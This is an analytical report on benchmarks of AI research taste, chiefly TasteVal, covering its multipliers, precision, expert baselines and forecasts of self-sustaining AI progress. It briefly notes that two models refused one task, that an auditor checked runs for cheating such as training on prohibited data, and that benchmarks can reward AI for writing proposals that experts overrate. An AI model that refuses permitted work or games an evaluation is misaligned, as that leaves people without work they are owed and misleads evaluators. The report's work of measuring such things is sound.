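The unpublished projects came from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which tested whether promising ideas lead to good research. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated research ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues then recruited researchers to carry out some of those ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a randomly assigned idea from them, without being told whether an AI or a person had written it.

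Forty-three researchers finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on the results. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
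|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before anyone carried out the projects, but lower on all four afterwards. With only 43 projects, none of these final differences was statistically significant. However, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every criterion.

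Si and colleagues found that, in most cases, an idea's score before it was carried out correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. So although the average scores for human ideas barely changed on three of the criteria, that doesn't mean reviewers could tell which human ideas would succeed. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the plans reviewers found most exciting tended to lead to less exciting papers.

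Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and considered how interesting it would be if it did. One said the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, they looked at whether the method beat simple alternatives, whether the comparisons were fair and how much computing it needed. Some AI plans were also too ambitious to complete in three months. Six AI plans included studies with human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring. None of the human ideas needed that change. When Si and colleagues excluded those six plans, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

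Other factors may explain part of the gap. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, and different people reviewed the plans and the papers. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, though they are based on results instead of plans.

Even so, the experiment shows a serious risk for benchmarks like TASTE, which ask experts to rate proposals that nobody has carried out. An AI can write proposals that experts overrate, and these benchmarks would give it a higher score for doing so.

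Paying researchers for 103 hours per idea is too expensive for routine testing, but AI agents can now do much of that work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system that writes and runs code to test whether AI-generated ideas improve training. An evolutionary search, which kept building on the ideas that worked best, found training methods that performed well above standard baselines within ten rounds. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for each successful idea, raised the average quality of ideas but not the best result, because the model settled on safe, simple ideas. A research team usually keeps only its best result, so a benchmark of taste that averages over ideas could favor the wrong system.

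### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal in October 2026 to measure experiment selection as a continuing process, in which the researcher uses each result to choose the next experiment. Its eight tasks cover work such as selecting training text, training language models from scratch, modeling human preferences and protecting models from hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and have not published them, to keep solutions out of models' training data.

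Two agents split the work. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, only describes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, always the AI model Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The Coder isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions.

The published example about training text in nine languages shows how a run might begin. The Researcher asks for a baseline with no filtering and an equal share of the 500 million tokens for each language. The Coder has to repeat the Zulu pages more than four times to fill their share. It then trains the model and reports the prediction error for each language. Next, the Researcher might try stricter filtering, or give Zulu a smaller share to see whether the repetition did harm.

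For this to measure the Researcher's taste, the Coder must not make research decisions. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder stops and reports what is missing. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and another rejects reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a second set that stays hidden throughout the run.

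Each run allows 120 hours of elapsed time and 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. Thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours, so a model can reason at length between experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Tasks averaged three attempts, and the best of three will typically be at about the 79th percentile of such experts.

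The 20 models date from 2023 to 2026, and Jaffe and Sherburn ran each one six times per task. They averaged each model's results over its runs but used the best human attempt as the baseline, so a model has to do better than a typical expert to reach it.

### Two ways to score the same run

The compute multiplier measures how quickly a researcher gets to a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours to reach the score / model's computing hours to reach it

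Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower final score. In their example, the expert uses all 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, so the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model does worse, spending 40 hours on a result the expert passed after 4, its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

The performance multiplier ignores time and compares only the final results. It measures each from a naive baseline, a deliberately weak solution that takes no taste to produce:

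performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

Suppose the score is a prediction error, so lower is better. The naive solution has an error of 5.0, the expert's solution 4.0 and the model's 3.9. The model's solution reduces the naive error by 1.1 and the expert's reduces it by 1.0, so the performance multiplier is 1.1 / 1.0 = 1.1.

The compute multiplier doesn't distinguish well between models that are far from the expert's level. Any model that never beats the expert's first attempt gets the same multiplier, however bad it is. Once a model beats the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how soon it did so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results using models they could measure against both references. The multipliers for the newest models, including Opus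 5.5, are converted from comparisons with another AI.

### What the models achieved

Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is equivalent to needing about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The table compares Opus 5.5 and eight other models with the expert baseline of 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
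|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Leaving that task out of every score barely changes their multipliers, which become 2.25 and 1.68. Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI auditor to look for cheating, such as training on prohibited data, and checked its findings by hand. They found none in the final submissions of the four leading models.

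The best models also cost far less than the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $282, including computing, while an expert's run cost about $9,123, mostly pay. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models might do much better with a budget equal to the experts'.

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). To find the turning point, Jaffe and Sherburn tested a break at each model's release date that left at least three models on either side. The release of GPT-5.2 on December 11 fitted best. The performance multiplier showed no significant break and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

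The two measures can diverge because progress on a task slows down. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.6 of its final value after 4 hours, 0.8 after 10 and 1.0 after 40. Three successive models finish at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 of that value, so the performance multiplier rises by 0.2 each time. But their compute multipliers are 0.1 (4/40), 0.25 (10/40) and 1 (40/40), so the first improvement multiplies compute efficiency by 2.5 and the second by 4.

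TasteVal's results fit this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold. Some of the acceleration since December may therefore have occurred because the reference curves flatten, not because the models' judgment improved faster.

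The compute and performance multipliers can also diverge when a model improves quickly at first and then stalls. A researcher who knows the literature may do well in the first few experiments and find little afterwards, which would make the compute multiplier high but leave the performance multiplier near 1. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5.0 on compute but not on performance. But recent models keep improving for longer than older ones, with 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still raising their score after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

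Which measure is better depends on the question. The AI Futures Model multiplies taste by the amount of experimentation, so a forecast needs something like the compute multiplier, and saved hours are valuable to a company no matter how flat the curve is. But Opus 5.5's solutions were only about 14% better than the expert's, measured from the naive baseline, so 2.30 doesn't mean they were more than twice as good. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have a best possible score far beyond what experts reach, so the small lead probably isn't due to a lack of room for improvement.

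Opus 5.0's compute multiplier also rose with more thinking, from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at the highest setting. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, this extended version was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary one, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. The extended version often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and decided in advance when it would abandon an experiment. A model's measured taste therefore depends partly on how much thinking the evaluator allows, which makes it hard to give each model a single score.

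Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts were an obvious use for the results, supported the benchmark's design. Hall and Myers have already read more into the trend than TasteVal measures, describing it as a doubling every three months in AI's ability to "self-direct research". TasteVal's Researcher never chooses the problem, and choosing questions was the newest models' weakness in Hall and Myers's own test. TasteVal's tasks are also deliberately easy to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule from two models, the models' multipliers roughly halved.

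### Whether splitting the roles lowered the scores

A model without access to the code might miss useful clues, so TasteVal could underestimate its taste. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself, running its own code and reading its own logs, with the same computing budget.

The model's compute multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 with a separate Coder, a ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). There was no sign that using a separate Coder lowered the multiplier, but the interval includes a reduction of almost a third. When working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to act on random variation in the scores.

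The check covers only Opus 4.8, which was also the Coder. It is probably easy for the model to write instructions that it can follow itself. A different company's model, or a person, might lose more from the split. Experts had more trouble with the arrangement than recent models did. The monitor rejected about 5.6 of the roughly 49 experiments proposed in the average expert baseline run, compared with about 0.5 of 24 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing.

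Rejected proposals use no computing time, so this may not have lowered the experts' scores much. Experts and models could also ask questions of another AI, which read the Coder's work log and reported on progress. Experts asked a median of 28 questions per run, while about a third of the model runs included none. Experts may have needed those answers because they were less used to delegating to a coding agent. The test with Opus 4.8 can't show whether the split affects people differently from models, but having some experts do the same tasks with their own code would.

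### Predicting a result and knowing when to trust it

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four of the tasks. Each model was given the earlier experiments in a run, their scores, and a description of the next experiment, and predicted that experiment's score.

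Since tasks use different units, they divided each error by the amount that scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

If scores had been changing by 0.02 at a time and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions wouldn't dominate the average.

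Forecasting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608, and forecasting that it would equal the best so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because identical experiments give slightly different results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum error at 0.211 by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. The best models are about halfway from 0.608 to that minimum, which puts their error near 0.41. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description, so the models may be closer to it than this suggests.

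Unlike Wen and colleagues' benchmark, this test has models predict how well an experiment will do rather than which of two methods will do better, and it uses experiments from real runs, including ones that improved nothing. No people took it, so we don't know whether experts would predict better. Models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

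That trend is much slower than a doubling every three months. The two are compatible, since small gains in prediction could save a lot of compute, but they suggest that better prediction isn't the only reason compute multipliers have risen. Models may also be proposing better experiments, though none of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an entirely new component.

Experts were still better than models at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured the noise first, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. People also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment. It rarely stopped experiments early, canceling about 0.6 per run, compared with 5.4 in the best human attempts. These observations come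 from the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed rather than from a separate test, so they don't show how large the difference is.

Fable 5.1 nevertheless beat the expert baseline, perhaps because mistakes of this kind do little harm to a TasteVal score. Suppose a researcher tries ten changes that make no difference and runs each once. The best will appear to help by about 1.54 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the researcher adopts that change, the final score stays the same, and the researcher can use the hours a careful expert would have spent on repeat runs for something else. TasteVal's scoring is also designed to have little noise.

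The same mistake could be expensive at an AI company if a team included the useless change in a much larger training run. An AI could therefore have a compute multiplier above 1 and still be worse than an expert at interpreting the results.

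## Whether a benchmark score can show that a threshold has been crossed

On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results in less than half their computing time. The superhuman AI researcher milestone requires the research taste of the top human researcher, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) counts setting research directions as part of that taste. To conclude from the TasteVal result that Opus 5.5 meets this requirement, an evaluator would have to know how precise the score is and how TasteVal's experts compare with researchers at AI companies. Skill on TasteVal's tasks would also have to carry over to a company's own research.

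### How precise the score is

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's compute multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, a factor of 3.8. In the December version of the AI Futures Model, the top researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. The uncertainty about one model's score is therefore about as wide as the gap between the median researcher and the best. If TasteVal's expert baseline were as good as a median researcher at an AI company, Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from barely better than the median to better than anyone there.

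Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn found that multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so running the same tasks more often would help little. An evaluator needs more tasks. Because the multiplier is a ratio, we can work in natural logarithms, where half the width of the interval is

ln(4.37/1.15) / 2 ≈ 0.6675

To know the multiplier to within about 20%, half the width would have to be ln 1.2 ≈ 0.1823. If variation between tasks dominates, the width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, which gives

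tasks needed = 8 × (0.6675/0.1823)² ≈ 107

Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and calculating from the other seven gives about 94 tasks rather than 107. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task, so 107 tasks would take about 3,200 hours. Three expert attempts at each would cost about $2.9 million at the price of the existing attempts. That is a lot for a small research group, but an AI company could afford it.

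The interval also doesn't account for how much the baseline would have changed if Jaffe and Sherburn had recruited different experts. To calculate the interval, they repeatedly resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the experts' results fixed.

Comparisons between models are more reliable because the errors are highly correlated, so a set of tasks that happens to suit one model tends to suit the others too. When Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method, for example by dropping the two newest models, the median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 when they counted only the first 10, 20 or 30 hours of computing.

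How much the imprecision matters depends on how the score is used. A factor of 3.8 is about 1.9 doublings, which takes less than six months at the recent rate, so a forecaster who trusts the trend can still estimate the year in which models will reach some level. But at the rate before December 2025, the same factor would take more than two years. The imprecision also matters more to a company that has promised to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, because it has to decide whether that particular model has crossed it.

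### Which humans the AI has beaten

The expert baseline for each task is the best of at least two attempts. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two attempts is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The best of three, the average number of attempts per task on TasteVal, is about 0.85 above. Beating the baseline is therefore harder than beating a typical recruit, but easier than matching the forecasters' top researcher, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median.

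The recruits also come from a different population, and nobody has measured how they compare with the current staff of leading AI companies. The table shows why this matters. It assumes that recruits vary as much as researchers do in the AI Futures Model, where each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, and that each baseline is the best of three attempts.

| Average recruit, compared with the median AI company researcher | Taste of the expert baseline | Compute multiplier needed to match the top researcher |
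|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation worse | 0.94 | 3.9 |
| Equal | 1.43 | 2.6 |
| One standard deviation better | 2.18 | 1.7 |

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 would pass only in the last row, and its interval includes all three thresholds.

Luck complicates this further, because the best attempt usually owes something to luck. If half of the variance between attempts is luck, attempts vary about 1.4 times as much as the experts' skill does, so the best of three lies 1.2 standard deviations of skill above the average recruit. In the middle row, the threshold then falls from 2.6 to 2.2, and Opus 5.5 would just pass. The 24 experts made 24 runs between them, so the data can't separate luck from skill, though having some experts attempt several tasks would help to do so.

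The baseline also combines different people's best attempts on eight tasks, and a single expert who did all eight would probably score below 1. That makes the comparison harder on the models. But the top researcher in the forecast is a person with broad influence over a company's work, and no such person took the test.

### What the tasks leave out

In TasteVal, researchers always know how their work will be scored, but a company's researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore withheld the scoring rule and the data for checking progress in versions of four tasks. In the instructions, they mentioned only that there would be hidden scoring.

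| Model | Multiplier with the rule, same four tasks | Multiplier without it | Share remaining (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline had seen the scoring rule, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who hadn't. If the experts' efficiency also halved, Opus 5.0 would be back at about 1.12.

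In the transcripts, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a good measure is an important part of research taste, and the standard version of TasteVal gives no credit for it. Still, the two models lost similar shares of their multipliers, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the rule is hidden.

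The results also lack novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component that didn't exist in the literature. The classifier labeled no submissions "invented", and it found no inventions among about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best tenth of runs.

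The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so they invented nothing either, and this result doesn't show that the models are less inventive. Even if experts invented something useful in one run out of a hundred, there would be a 79% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 runs. The result does show that a researcher can beat TasteVal's baseline by combining known methods well. If the top human researcher is valuable mainly for occasionally inventing a new method, TasteVal measures a different advantage.

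Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. They also rated their TasteVal tasks on METR's 16-point "messiness" scale, which counts features that make real work harder than a test. The tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. TasteVal is fairly realistic by that measure, but Jaffe and Sherburn think the missing features, such as real-time coordination with other agents, are among the most important for frontier research.

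TasteVal also measures how well a researcher uses one graphics processor for a long time, whereas a company runs many experiments at once. A researcher who runs ten experiments in a row can use each result to design the next, but one who runs all ten together has to choose them without that information and so benefits more from picking experiments that cover different possibilities.

As a result, saving hours on one processor isn't equivalent to having more processors. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold increase in experiment compute counts as only about a 4.5-fold increase. By the same rule, doubling experimental progress would take about 2.9 times as many processors, even if compute were the only limit. Jaffe and Sherburn think models' efficiency with parallel compute is probably improving faster than TasteVal's multiplier, but they didn't test this.

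Finally, TasteVal doesn't test problem selection, which was the newest models' weak point in Hall and Myers's comparison. A model could match the top researcher on all of TasteVal's tasks and still choose the wrong problem for a company's staff to work on for a year.

### Whether small-scale results hold at large scale

The model in TasteVal's published example has about 33.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Leading companies train far larger models. If the best method for a small model is often a bad one for a large model, skill at finding methods for small models may be worth little.

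Companies face the same problem, because they also try ideas on small models first. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the practice ubiquitous in language model development but not always reliable. On some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until they are trained with a lot of compute, so a small run can't distinguish a good method from a bad one.

The evidence on choosing training data is fairly encouraging. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same datasets. The small model used 175 times less compute, but its prediction errors correlated strongly with the large model's across the training datasets. The strength of the correlation depended on the test text and the small model's size.

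*DataDecide* (2025) tested whether developers should extrapolate from several small model sizes or rank data recipes at one size. Ranking at one size predicted the winners at larger scale well, and none of eight extrapolation methods used compute more efficiently. Because ranking at one size can't show that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, its success suggests that this happens fairly rarely.

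Rankings are less stable for post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight algorithms at four model sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, in about 240 controlled runs. The best algorithm depended on model size, the task and how strictly the scoring matched answers. However, changing the loss function, the formula that training minimizes, typically moved results by only about one percentage point, compared with about ten for changing the broader type of training. Nearly equal methods can easily swap places, so the reversals may matter less for large improvements.

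This is still a concern for forecasts. The forecasters in METR's 2025 pilot study thought improvements after the main training run were the part of AI progress most likely to accelerate rapidly. If they are right, AI may speed up research most where small experiments are a poor guide.

Researchers can sometimes predict when a small-scale result will reverse at a larger scale. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a film recommender whose developers added genres to its training prompts. This made recommendations worse with a small amount of training data and better with the full amount. One small test would have led the developers to reject the genres, but the effect changed predictably with the amount of data, so a series of small tests could have revealed the benefit.

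*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more cautious about data. It argues that small runs can guide changes to the model itself as long as the training data stays fixed, because prediction error then reflects capability. Once the data changes, a lower error doesn't always mean a more capable model. *DataDecide* is more optimistic, and it checked its predictions against larger models' accuracy on tasks, which gives its results some weight. But TasteVal's example scores a choice of data by prediction error alone, as *Small-Scale Experiments* warns against doing.

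Some improvements may barely show up on small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better pretraining algorithms have made compute go 1.5 times further each year at small scale, and 2.5 times further at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. A researcher who worked only with small models would have seen little of the gain at the frontier.

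All of this evidence concerns whether methods keep their ranking, but a milestone depends on whether researchers keep theirs. In the earlier model of choosing one idea from ten, suppose that payoffs at small scale correlate at 0.8 with payoffs at large scale. If researchers' forecasts carry no other information about the large scale, one researcher's ρ drops from 0.6 to 0.48 and another's from 0.3 to 0.24, so the first researcher's picks are still worth twice as much.

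TasteVal doesn't test whether researchers can predict which gains will survive at larger scale. If some can, the ranking of researchers could change. People who have worked on large training runs have had a chance to learn this skill, so an AI could beat them on small models but lose to them at choosing which of ten small successes deserves the company's next big run.

### What the AI Futures Model predicts with TasteVal's rate

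Forecasts depend heavily on whether TasteVal's results transfer. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement on TasteVal into the AI Futures Model, measured against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of general ability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points. The table shows how the results of 10,000 simulations change.

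| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

The estimated probability of accelerating progress rises from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. They assume that the recent rate continues and that taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as it does on TasteVal. They also assume that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as problem selection, improve at the same rate.

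The evidence for a faster rate is weak even if those assumptions hold, because the interval for TasteVal's rate includes Kokotajlo's 8 points. If the true figure were 8.8, the chance of a taste-only singularity would presumably fall slightly below 51%.

The importance of the last assumption depends on how the parts of taste combine. If overall taste is skill at problem selection multiplied by skill at experiment selection, doubling the second doubles the total, even if the first never improves. But taste could also be an average in which each part has a limited weight. With a geometric average and equal weights,

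overall taste = √(problem selection × experiment selection)

If problem selection didn't improve at all, overall taste would double only every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed. But if problem selection doubled at least once every 31 points or so, overall taste would improve faster than he assumed. So in this version, the higher estimate requires AI to get better at choosing problems, though not as fast as it has improved at TasteVal. No benchmark has measured that progress well.

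### Whether better taste could make AI progress self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question with a simpler model. More capable AI increases research effort, which improves algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. AI progress accelerates without any growth in human labor or compute if

return to research × increase in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 ECI points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.154, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

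Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase per point at about 9%. Anthropic's researchers reported working four times faster with AI, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent. Spreading the speedup over those points gives (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the increase per point is probably growing.

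They leave research taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second way for AI to speed up research, by getting more from each experiment. At TasteVal's rate, each ECI point makes experimental compute go further by ln 2/4.6 ≈ 0.151. They assume that the original model doesn't already count this benefit, and that AI directs all experiments in a lab that spends nothing on human researchers. If s is the share of spending on experiments and the rest pays for running AI researchers, the condition becomes

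0.151 × s + γ × (1 − s) > 0.154

Here γ is how much more work an AI researcher does on the same compute for each additional ECI point. For progress to be self-sustaining, γ has to exceed about 0.157 if half of the money goes to experiments, or about 0.21 if 95% does. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so progress would be self-sustaining over most of that range in either case.

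This result is also fragile. At the slow end of TasteVal's interval, one doubling every 8.8 points, a lab that spent half its money on experiments would need a γ of about 0.23. And if human researchers still received a third of the spending and experiments took more than about 30%, the condition would fail for every γ in the range.

Real companies have been closer to that last case. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Together, these estimates would put experiments at about 60% of spending. The figures are old, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its coding agents' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. But the figures show how far a company would have to change before the calculation applied to it.

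Even if the condition holds, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model needs. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. Training then costs 55% as much as before, and further improvements to that part can't bring the cost below 50% of the original. TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to check, so a rapid rise in scores could reflect progress on only one of the two parts.

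The calculation also can't show that the superhuman AI researcher has arrived, because it assumes a lab that no longer needs human researchers. An evaluator would first have to establish that AI can choose both the lab's problems and its experiments.

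## What a valid benchmark of experiment selection would need

An AI can score well on a test of experiment selection without having good taste. It may share the experts' opinions, start from a better list of options, write better code, remember the results or get lucky with the tasks. To treat a score as a capability milestone, an evaluator has to rule out these explanations, which leads to nine requirements. If the research problem is fixed, an AI company could meet most of them for well under a million dollars.

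### Results for every option

The score should depend on what the experiments achieved, because a test based on expert opinion penalizes an AI for avoiding the experts' mistakes. A benchmark has this problem if no AI could outscore one that perfectly copies the experts' judgments, as is the case with TASTE. Expert opinions also change, and *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that treating one-time ratings as fixed truth risks overstating AI's progress.

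A valid benchmark also needs the evaluator, not the AI, to define success. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments and set a threshold for success for each one. On one paper, four sets of proposals included a test of the same hypothesis, and all four results supported it. Three tests passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, but the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. Across the study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed their own tests about half as often as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, largely because they set stricter tests.

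Random variation can also produce a false winner. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked which of three training recipes would work best on an artificial dataset. They trained every recipe with ten random seeds and kept only the questions with a clear winner whatever the seed. This makes the answers reliable but removes the close decisions.

A valid benchmark also needs results for the options that the AI or researcher rejected. Without them, someone with no taste can look better than someone with excellent taste just by choosing from a better list. A benchmark meets this requirement if the evaluator can calculate how well a random choice from the same list would have done.

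The simplest way to get these results is to run every experiment. Kanke had AI agents attempt all 415 proposed experiments, including the ones ranked last, and the median one took 12 minutes to implement. Each set contained five experiments. The model's first choice was the one that AI auditors valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is not clear evidence of taste, because the experiment each model wrote down first did about as well. The first choice's advantage over it was only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). Both comparisons required results from experiments that the models had not ranked first.

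Running everything also shows how much better a perfect choice would have been. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had an AI agent write 15 candidate solutions at each step of a machine-learning task, then used a second AI system to pick one to run. Picking at random gave an average score of 0.684, while running all 15 and keeping the best at each step gave 0.748. A system that only read the plans and code reached 0.711, and one that could also run small pilot experiments reached 0.729. We can express these scores as shares of the possible gain:

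share of possible gain = (score with the system's choices − score with random choices) / (score with the best choices − score with random choices)

Reading alone captured about 42% of the possible gain, and pilot experiments raised this to about 70%.

### Running a random sample of the rejects

When running every experiment is too expensive, an evaluator can run a random sample of the rejected ones. Research funders have done something similar with partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers draw up a shortlist, and the council picks projects to fund from it at random.

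Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used this lottery as a randomized experiment. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared the winners' output with the losers'. HERC, the Oxford health economics center whose researchers took part, says the results don't settle whether funding affects later output. With 88 people split evenly, such a comparison has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is fairly large, about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

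The New Zealand trial tested how funding affects researchers, not how well reviewers choose proposals. To test the reviewers, we would compare their scores with later results among the lottery's winners, who are a random sample of the shortlist. This would still leave out proposals that weren't shortlisted. The British Academy's lottery for Small Research Grants has the same gap, because only the roughly 60% of applicants who pass a quality check enter the draw. A lottery may also change who applies, since the Academy now gets over 1,100 applications a round, up from about 600 before the lottery.

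A lab that wants to test taste should therefore give every candidate some chance of a run, including the ones everybody dislikes. The chances can differ as long as the lab records them. If the lab runs candidate i with probability pᵢ, that result counts 1/pᵢ times:

estimated average payoff of N candidates = (1/N) × sum of payoffᵢ/pᵢ over the candidates that ran

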